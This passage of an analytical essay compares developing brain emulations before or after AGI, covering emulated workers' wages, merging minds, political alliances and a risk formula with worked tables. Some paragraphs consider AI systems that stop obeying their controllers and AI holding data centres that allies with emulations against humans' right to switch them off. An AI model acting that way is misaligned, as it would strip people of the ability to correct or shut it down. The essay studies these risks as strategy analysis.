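That work might pay very little. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with AGI and finds that wages settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* includes its author's guess of a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds are only for wages, and living standards would also depend on investments and public support.

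Some customers might pay more because a person did the work. Susskind's main example is chess. Computers have beaten the best players since 1997, yet the human game is more popular than it has been for decades, because audiences enjoy watching people test their limits. He also expects people to want human judgement in decisions with moral weight. An emulated person might not benefit from either preference. Spectators could regard an emulated chess player as another computer, and a defendant might object to an emulated judge. Emulations would do better where customers wanted the work of a particular person, such as a new book by a dead novelist, although thousands of copies of the novelist would soon make the books less special.

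Hanson thinks human minds could keep much more of the work than this. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicted that emulations, even if they took many centuries, would arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods. But in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he allows that AI in "more alien forms" might dominate the economy.

In *A Tangled Task Future*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses which tasks software and emulations would each take over. A task is tangled if whoever does it has to coordinate it closely with many other tasks. He expects software to take over the least tangled tasks first, such as monitoring equipment, operating machines and drafting designs. Management, persuasion, settling disputes and anything close to law or government would come later. Once emulations arrive, each remaining task would go to whichever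 kind of mind does it better. Hanson sees two lasting advantages for minds descended from humans. The world's tools, languages and laws already suit them, and the brain's many abilities work together far better than the parts of any large program.

Language models have weakened both points. They learned from human writing, so they can already use tools and documents made for people. Developers also train each model as a whole, so they don't have to write its abilities as separate modules and connect them. The models now write, advise and plan, which Hanson counted among the tangled tasks. His argument still applies somewhat to jobs that depend on years of relationships inside one organisation, but AI systems could learn those jobs too if they stayed long enough.

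Hanson adds in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that older technologies often survive beside newer ones, so emulations should find some work whenever they arrive. He thinks his scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income. A reader of the blog offered to bet that emulations' salaries would never reach that share. The reader would be more likely to win, because AI will likely arrive first and keep getting cheaper.

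### Joining minds to AI and to each other

Emulated people could also try to keep up by attaching AI to their own minds. In the version Eth describes, the AI part carries out the human part's wishes. He notes that engineers could connect AI to a virtual brain much more easily than to a living one, and that a fast emulation would hold the AI back less than a biological person would.

An emulation working with an AI would still hold it back. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and an AI tool works a thousand times faster. If the tool does nine hours' worth and a biological human does the rest, the job takes just over an hour. With an emulation running at five times human speed in place of the human, it takes about 12 minutes. The AI alone would need 36 seconds. To reach even half the AI's speed, the emulated person would have to cut her share of the work from 10% to about 0.5%. The history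 of chess is also discouraging. After losing to a computer, Garry Kasparov hoped that a human with a machine would keep beating a machine alone, but Susskind doubts that the human now adds anything.

Emulated people might also merge with one another. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) examines minds joined so closely that each can consciously recall whatever the other knows. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have thought to ask about. Merging could also create trust, since two partners who had become one mind could no longer betray each other.

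Connecting two living brains this way is far beyond current technology. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves, while an implant that Sotala and Valpola cite had 96 electrodes. In emulations the connections would be software, so a programmer could add as many as the computer could handle. Each brain would still have to learn what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola think this could take months or years for a biological brain and an artificial extension. They also rely on a disputed theory that all areas of the cortex use variations of one algorithm.

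If merging worked, competition might pressure people into it. An emulation's earnings can pay for more copies of it, so a small advantage at work can spread quickly. In Sotala and Valpola's example, one worker is a tenth of a percentage point more effective than the next best, and if every employer prefers to copy that worker, it can end up with millions more copies. Minds that did not care about remaining separate individuals could gain such an advantage and eventually outnumber the rest. Sotala and Valpola imagine an extreme case in which merged minds have shared almost all their memories and differ only in their ultimate goals.

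Several things could slow the merging of minds. Two people who both support communism might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could deliberately build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. Legislatures might restrict merging, though Sotala and Valpola doubt that a ban would have much effect if the advantages were large and violations hard to detect. Some readers of Overcoming Bias questioned the advantages. Programmers usually keep programs separate and let them exchange only certain kinds of message, because a tangle of direct connections is very hard to repair.

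Randal Koene of Carboncopies welcomes this kind of competition. In *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), he argues that natural selection operates at every scale, so minds able to adapt to many environments will eventually occupy most of the places where intelligence exists. Human brains evolved to spread genes in one environment, the Earth's biosphere, but he thinks people value the pattern of their thinking, not their DNA. Emulation would free that pattern from biology and give researchers access to every operation of the mind. They could then improve it gradually, so that minds descended from humans kept pace with other intelligent systems.

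Chalmers (2014) similarly writes in *Mind Uploading* that people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run.

A critic can reply that people who merge gain only by becoming less human. In the ten-hour job, the emulated person became faster only by leaving more of the work to the AI. She might still choose the goals, as a company's founder does while employees do nearly everything else. But if she is too slow to check what the AI part is doing, she has to trust it, and she is no safer than anyone else who gives instructions to an AI system. Merging with other people raises a similar problem, because those who care least about staying themselves gain the most.

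Koene accepts part of this. He warns that the human mind may depend on a delicate balance, so that most changes would endanger its survival, and he therefore wants to make changes tentatively. Some human traits may also survive because they are useful. One of the blog's readers suggested that whatever lets people love a spouse also lets them feel loyal to a firm, so an employer who removed it would get a worse worker. Koene's argument shows that something descended from human minds might last, but it offers much less hope to a biological person who does not want to be scanned, or to an emulated person who wants to remain recognisably the same.

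### Whose side emulated people would take

Biological humans who lived on investments would need someone to enforce their ownership. Hanson hopes emulated people would do this for the same reasons that workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings. Robbing one group would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on, and workers have personal ties to retirees. Emulated people would expect to retire too, and many would remember a biological family.

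Caplan thinks speed defeats this argument. Emulations in Hanson's book live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, a hundred generations in a year would bring the chance to about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. But the result depends heavily on speed. At five times human speed, a generation of 25 years takes five calendar years, so the same assumption gives only a 2% chance over two decades. Caplan does not actually expect a seizure, because he thinks employers would select emulations for docility.

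Shared property law would protect humans best if emulated people owned substantial property too. Suppose emulations own 10% of all wealth and could try to seize the rest, at the risk of destroying the legal system and ending up with nothing. If they cared only about their expected wealth, they would try unless the chance of ruin was above 90%. If they owned half, a chance above 50% would deter them. Biological humans might therefore be safer owning a smaller share of the wealth in a world where emulations could save and invest. But in Hanson's scenario, emulations earn barely more than their rent, so most would have little to lose.

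Emulated people would face a greater economic threat from AI systems than from biological humans. AI could take their jobs and outbid them for the computers they run on. Emulated people might then ask biological voters to reserve some computers for them, much as a government reserves housing for people who cannot afford the market price. In return, they could help supervise AI systems that think too fast for biological officials to follow.

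The risk of being stolen or deleted could instead lead emulated people to side with AI systems, which would face the same risk. Both groups would want secure data centres and reliable electricity, and both might object if biological humans kept the legal right to switch them off. An AI system that controlled the data centres could offer emulated people protection that human courts had refused them. Biological humans could prevent such an alliance by making it a serious crime to steal or delete a mind. Those who had stored scans of their own brains would want this law for their own protection.

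Emulated people would probably not act as one group. A wealthy emulation that owned data centres would have interests similar to a human investor's, while an enslaved copy might help anyone who promised to free it. Copies of a single person might put one another first, as in the superorganisms Shulman describes. If AGI came first, there would also be too few early emulations to determine how humans fared. A few thousand expensive emulated people could advise and persuade, but humans' safety would depend mainly on whom the AI systems obeyed.

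The table compares four forms these relationships might eventually take. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above, and a real society could combine several of these forms.

| Arrangement | Human income | Human control | Main way it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations dominant | High for people with investments, close to nothing from wages | Through ownership and votes, as long as emulated officials uphold the law | Emulated people with little property of their own seize human wealth |
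| AI dominant | Investments or public payments, plus low wages for work that customers want from a person | Complete or almost none, depending on whom the AI systems obey | The AI systems stop obeying, or the few people who direct them stop sharing the income |
| Merged minds | High for people who merge successfully, while others depend on investments or support | Only as much as the human part of each merged mind keeps | Competition favours minds with a smaller and smaller human part |
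| Legal balance | Steady returns on property, with taxes to support people who own none | Shared, with no group able to overrule the others | One group grows so much faster than the rest that it no longer needs the law |

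## Comparing emulation first with AGI first

People would probably still build AGI after developing emulation, so putting emulation first adds its own risks without removing those of AGI. That order is worth choosing only if it would make the arrival of AGI safer by enough to outweigh the added risks.

### One transition or two

Bostrom's argument against developing emulations first is that people would have to survive their arrival and then the arrival of more powerful de novo AGI. An emulation has to keep the brain's basic design, while engineers can give a de novo system any design that works. Both might eventually exceed every biological human, but de novo AGI would presumably improve faster and become more capable. If de novo AGI came first and went well, emulations might still follow, but a well-aligned superintelligence could manage their arrival. Eth reads Bostrom as initially undecided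 and later leaning towards developing de novo AGI first for this reason.

The argument against developing emulation first is strongest if AGI is equally dangerous whoever builds it. If each transition has a 10% risk of catastrophe, going through both emulation and AGI carries a 19% risk, compared with 10% for AGI alone.

Salamon, presenting her joint work with Shulman, agreed that a world of emulations would not last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so the period ends either in AGI or in a permanent halt to research. But she pointed out that the present situation won't last either. She named four outcomes that could last: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one that they fail to control. She thought passing through emulation would probably make the good outcomes more likely, because emulated people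 could be a platform for building AGI carefully.

Eth accepts that there would be two transitions and that the second, to AGI, would be much more dangerous, but he reaches the opposite conclusion to Bostrom. He argues that if most of the danger comes from AGI, emulation matters mainly through its effect on how people build AGI, and a moderate improvement in that could outweigh all the risk of the transition to emulation. He adds that if a team of very capable emulated people could not build AGI safely, biological people would be even less likely to succeed. This is true if both teams work under the same conditions, but a better team could still do worse if it had stronger rivals or less calendar time.

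80,000 Hours adapts its list of considerations from Bostrom's chapter on strategy. In favour of emulation, people have long experience of understanding human minds, an emulation might inherit human motives, and emulations of simple animals would give some warning before human ones. Against it, the research could bring forward powerful AI of every kind, including neuromorphic AI, and humanity might face two dangerous transitions instead of one. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall. It thinks the work could be extremely valuable to someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI and expects the research to make emulation substantially more likely to come first.

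It is doubtful that emulation would give much warning. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, suggested that it could arrive unusually abruptly, because researchers would be copying a technology that evolution had already built. She compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology, where small improvements in lock-picking produce nothing until the lock opens.

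Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that scientists could also learn useful principles from brains along the way, though he still thought emulation particularly likely to cause a jump. The jump would happen if imaging and computing became good enough while neuroscience remained poor. He thought the same reasoning made emulation less likely, since what people learned from brains might speed up other AI first. If he is right, the path to emulation that helps other AI least would also give the least warning, because people would have no partial understanding of the brain to apply to other AI and no gradual progress to show that emulation was close.

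### What could make the second transition safer

Emulated researchers could do more thinking before AGI arrived. Salamon uses the example of a project with a four-year lead, based on the United States having the atomic bomb for about four years before any other country did. If the project's emulated researchers ran at five times human speed, they could use that lead to do twenty years' worth of thinking about safety instead of rushing to stay ahead.

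The first project might be able to use only part of such a lead. If a rival had its own emulations a year later, the first project would have had just five years of thinking that its rival could not match. Companies without emulations would also continue to develop AI, and a four-year lead over the next emulation project would not protect against a company six months from AGI.

Salamon also expected computers to seem slower to emulated researchers than to biological ones. She mentioned Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. As computers get faster, biological people still think at the same speed, so they have less time to understand what an AI program is doing. If faster computers also sped up emulations, the emulated researchers would keep pace.

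This would work best if individual chips became faster. But AI developers also gain from adding more chips, which would not make an emulation think much faster because its speed is limited by the time messages take to travel between chips. If a computing centre grew a hundredfold using the same kind of chips, it could run a hundred times as many AI experiments at once, but each emulated supervisor would think no faster than before. The centre could run more supervisors, but they would have to divide up the work and share what they found.

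Coordination might also become easier. Salamon suggested that governments could design safety measures for emulations before the technology arrived, because they would know roughly what sort of mind to expect. Some of the same treaties and inspectors might then work for AGI. Emulated people might be more cautious, since they could expect to live indefinitely. They might also take warnings about the next radical technological change more seriously, having already lived through one.

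Eth finds some support for this in Hanson's work. Hanson expects most emulated workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. He also sees weak evidence that they would coordinate better and prepare more for large disasters. But he expects these traits because employers in a mature emulation economy would choose whom to copy. The first few emulations might not have them, and someone might build AGI before such an economy exists.

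Emulated people could also supply evidence about human values. One approach to alignment has an AI learn what people want by observing their behavior and receiving their feedback. Eth argues that emulated people could provide much more behavior and feedback in the same period, citing Hanson's estimate that they might typically think a thousand times faster than biological people. At early speeds and prices the advantage would be small, because the same money would buy at least 40 times as many hours of feedback from biological experts. Emulations would help mainly with questions that need one person to reflect for years.

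A diverse group of emulated people might also do some of that reflection for humanity. Eth connects this with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AGI should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Emulated people from many cultures could actually learn more, think faster and spend years working out where their wishes agreed. However, biological humans would have to decide whether they might have reached the same conclusions themselves or whether the group's thinking had drifted away from theirs.

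### What could make it more dangerous

Emulated researchers could work on making AI more powerful instead of safer. The first owner of emulations might be an AI company, which would earn more from better AI than from proving that its rivals' systems were unsafe. Even an owner who cared about safety might assign emulations to AI development after hearing that a competitor had done so.

An economy of emulations could make this pressure worse. Eth acknowledges that Hanson's world would be much more competitive than ours, and that firms might come to see safeguards as a luxury. A company with large profits can delay a product for a year of testing, but one that pays its emulated staff barely more than their computers cost, and whose customers can switch immediately, may not survive the delay.

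AGI would also arrive in a world with more hardware suited to it. If 1,000 emulated people were running on 20,000 chips each, those 20 million chips could instead run 200,000 copies of an AGI that needed 100 chips per copy. If the emulated economy had expanded the stock of chips tenfold before AGI arrived, they could run two million copies. Whoever controlled the computing centres could make the switch as soon as the software was ready. The transition to AGI could therefore be very abrupt, even if the earlier transition to emulation had been slow and familiar.

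Finally, working emulations could make neuromorphic AI easier to build. Eth admits this but thinks intelligent emulated people might recognise the danger and avoid it. He also suggests that they could make safer de novo AGI possible sooner in calendar time, so the world would give up less by waiting for it. The most careful emulated people might well choose to wait, but they would also have to stop everyone else from copying and training parts of an emulated brain.

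### Whether faster thinking favours safety

In the 2026 discussion of emulation research, Byrnes doubted that people with enhanced intelligence would make AI less dangerous. He expects them to do better alignment research but also better capability research, leaving the world in a similar position overall. The same doubt applies to researchers who think faster. If every project's staff thinks five times faster, a safety test that needs five years of thought takes only one, but competitors also do five years of work in that year.

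Faster thinking would change the order only if alignment depended on thinking more than AI development did. Suppose that building AGI takes ten years of thinking and ten years of waiting for experiments, one after the other. Alignment takes 28 years in total, so at normal speed AGI arrives eight years too early. Now let researchers think five times faster while experiments take as long as before. AGI arrives after 2 + 10 = 12 years. The result for alignment depends on how those 28 years were divided:

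| Alignment work | Time with fivefold thinking speed | Which finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years of thinking, 4 of experiments | 8.8 years | Alignment, by 3.2 years |
| 14 years of each | 16.8 years | AGI, by 4.8 years |
| 4 years of thinking, 24 of experiments | 24.8 years | AGI, by 12.8 years |

These figures are invented, but they show that speed could help, fail to help enough or make matters worse. Modern AI development relies heavily on large training runs, which emulated researchers could not shorten by thinking faster. This limit favours safety if alignment is mostly a theoretical problem. If researchers can make progress only by studying systems that are almost AGI, much of their work has to wait until those systems exist, and speed mostly makes the danger arrive sooner.

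Byrnes argues that alignment research includes long sequences of steps that people cannot do in parallel, and that even enhanced researchers would have limited time for them. This gives some reason to think extra time would be useful. Fast emulations could complete such a sequence in fewer calendar years. However, faster thought would do much less to speed up work on the human connectome he wants, because that work depends on laboratory work.

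Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about what extra time alone would achieve. In a passage quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, he guesses that researchers of ordinary ability with a hundred years to work on alignment would choose a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone. If he is right, emulated researchers would need to be smarter as well as faster, so the plan would depend on altering their minds without damaging their values.

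If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers two reasons to prefer smarter humans even so. Its page *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody knows how to check whether its proposed solution is safe. Smarter people might find a solution without first having to trust an unaligned machine. This could be a reason to want emulated researchers even if AI could do the work more cheaply, provided the emulations were more trustworthy than the AI.

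If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that smarter people who failed to solve alignment could still reduce the risk by designing better treaties, government policies, professional rules and social norms. This partly answers Byrnes, since more capable people could get better at stopping dangerous projects as well as at running them. But even if emulated diplomats drafted an excellent treaty in a week, approval could take years because it would need agreement from governments, courts and voters, most of whom would still think at biological speed.

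*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, makes a general case for making people more capable, arguing that those who can understand and affect the world more usually get more of what they value. It also applies the reversal test, which checks for an unjustified preference for the status quo. Someone who thinks smarter people would increase the danger should ask whether less intelligent people would reduce it, and if not, why present abilities happen to be about right. The essay does not present this as a proof, and it acknowledges that people who develop AGI would become more capable too. A person could also pass the test by answering that less intelligent AI researchers would make the world safer.

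Controlling who gets faster therefore matters more than speed in general. If one careful group had the only emulations and assigned them all to alignment, alignment work would speed up while AI development continued as before. In the example above where 24 of alignment's 28 years are thinking, alignment would take 8.8 years and AGI would take 20. If every AI company also had the technology, alignment's lead would shrink from 11.2 years to 3.2. In the example with 14 years of each kind of work, alignment would finish first if only the careful group had emulations, but AGI would come first if the AI companies had them too.

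### Calculating when emulation first is safer

Three quantities are enough for a simple comparison. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if people build AGI without emulations. Let *e* be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *b* the later risk from AGI in a world that has survived the first transition. The total risk with emulation first is:

*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*

The factor (1 − *e*) is there because humanity faces the second danger only if it survives the first. Emulation first is safer when this total is below *a*, which means that:

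*b* < (*a* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%. Then *b* must be below 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8%. Emulated people would have to make AGI about a fifth less dangerous to compensate for the danger they added. If they halved the risk from AGI to 10%, the total risk would be 14.5%, which is 5.5 percentage points lower than with AGI first.

The table gives the highest value of *b* at which emulation first breaks even, with the necessary reduction from *a* in brackets.

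| Risk from AGI without emulations (*a*) | *e* = 1% | *e* = 5% | *e* = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% (9% lower) | 5.3% (47% lower) | Impossible |
| 20% | 19.2% (4% lower) | 15.8% (21% lower) | 10.1% (49% lower) |
| 50% | 49.5% (1% lower) | 47.4% (5% lower) | 43.8% (12% lower) |

Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe therefore needs much less confidence in emulated people to prefer emulation first than someone who puts the chance at 10%. This is why 80,000 Hours considers emulation research valuable only if one is pessimistic about other AI.

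The invented figures for sudden arrival and poor computer security give a total of about 11%. If *e* is 11%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, emulation first would be barely safer, with a risk of 19.9%. If better security cut *e* to 6%, the risk would fall to 15.4%.

The time between emulation and AGI also matters. Suppose the risk from AGI starts at 20% and halves with every 20 years of thinking by emulated researchers. They would need 6.8 years of thinking to bring it below 15.8%, or about 1.4 calendar years at five times human speed. If AGI arrived one year after emulation, *b* would still be 16.8% and emulation first would be more dangerous. After two years, *b* would be 14.1% and emulation first would be safer. If Yudkowsky is right that even a century of thinking at ordinary ability would not help, a delay of a year or two would not be enough.

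A second danger is the kind of AGI that emulated people might build. Suppose that in their world de novo AGI carried a 10% risk and neuromorphic AI carried a 25% risk. If neuromorphic AI had a 30% chance of coming next, *b* would average 14.5%, still below the limit. At 40%, *b* would average 16%, and emulation first would lose its advantage.

### Adding the effect of a research push

A funder cannot choose the order directly. Money for emulation research might make emulation more likely to come first, but it might do the same for neuromorphic AI. Suppose the research moves a probability *q* from de novo AGI first to emulation first, and another probability *r* from de novo AGI first to neuromorphic AI first. If neuromorphic AI carries a risk *n*, the research reduces the total risk when:

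*q*[*a* − *e* − (1 − *e*)*b*] > *r*(*n* − *a*)

The left side is the gain from making emulation more likely to come first, and the right side is the harm from spillover. With illustrative values of *a* = 20%, *e* = 5%, *b* = 10%, *n* = 30% and *q* = 20%, the gain is 20% of 5.5 percentage points, or 1.1 points. These values make neuromorphic AI ten percentage points riskier than de novo AGI, so the two sides are equal when *r* is 11%.

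A value of 20% for *q* is generous, since AGI is much more likely to arrive first on present forecasts. The ratio of *r* to *q* is more informative. With these risks, a programme of any size lowers the total risk only if *r* is less than 0.55 times *q*. A programme that made emulation one percentage point more likely to come first would therefore have to make neuromorphic AI less than 0.55 points more likely, and it would lower the total risk by at most 0.055 points.

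Eth sets a stricter condition. He supports speeding up emulation only if doing so raises the chance that emulation arrives first, lowers the chance that de novo AGI does, and does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI does. In the formula, this means *r* must be zero or negative. His rule is safer when nobody can reliably estimate the gain from emulation, though it would reject some programmes that the formula favours.

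If *r* is 5%, the research lowers the total risk by 0.6 percentage points. The table shows which assumptions matter most by listing how far each number could change on its own before the research stopped helping.

| Quantity | Starting value | Break-even value | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AGI without emulations (*a*) | 20% | 17.6% | −2.4 |
| Later risk from AGI among emulations (*b*) | 10% | 13.2% | +3.2 |
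| Risk from emulations arriving (*e*) | 5% | 8.3% | +3.3 |
| Added chance of neuromorphic AI first (*r*) | 5% | 11% | +6.0 |
| Added chance of emulation first (*q*) | 20% | 9.1% | −10.9 |
| Risk from neuromorphic AI (*n*) | 30% | 42% | +12.0 |

The result is most sensitive to *a*, the risk from AGI without emulations. If de novo AGI is safer than expected, putting emulation before it helps less, and replacing it with neuromorphic AI does more harm. But changing *a* alone is unrealistic, since easier alignment would help emulated builders too. If *b* stayed at half of *a*, then *a* could fall to 16.1% before the research stopped helping. The result would then be most sensitive to *b*, and evidence about *b* is especially scarce because nobody has observed emulated people building anything.

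If neuromorphic AI turns out to be no more dangerous than de novo AGI, the right side of the formula is zero or negative, and spillover does no harm by this measure. If scientists understood the brain's social drives before its learning algorithms, as Byrnes hopes, and developers used that knowledge, *n* might fall to that level. Bostrom's ranking of neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous kind assumes a much less favourable order of discoveries.

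### What the formula leaves out

Some omissions would favour emulation first, while others would count against it:

- **A permanent halt.** Emulated people might agree never to build AGI. If there were a 25% chance of this, *b* could be as high as 21.1% in the basic example, slightly above the risk of AGI built without emulations. But a regime strong enough to enforce a permanent halt might itself be a dictatorship, which *e* would have to include.
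- **Danger after AGI.** Bostrom's argument assumes that AGI would make the later arrival of emulations safe. If that arrival still carried a 2% risk, AGI first would have a total risk of 21.6%, and *b* could be as high as 17.5%.
- **Earlier arrival of everything.** Research could bring every kind of AI forward without changing the order, leaving less time to prepare. In that case *q* and *r* would both be zero and the formula would show no effect, even though *a* might have risen.
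- **Waiting.** A programme that delayed AGI for decades would leave humanity exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers for longer. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, 30 extra years would add about three percentage points, more than half of the 5.5-point gain in the example.
- **Mixed orders.** If AGI came both before and after emulation, the formula would need separate risks for each AGI and would have to account for the first one's influence on the second.
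- **Different kinds of catastrophe.** The calculation treats extinction and permanent dictatorship as equally bad. It also ignores suffering among emulated people, which could make emulation first worse even if humanity survived both transitions.
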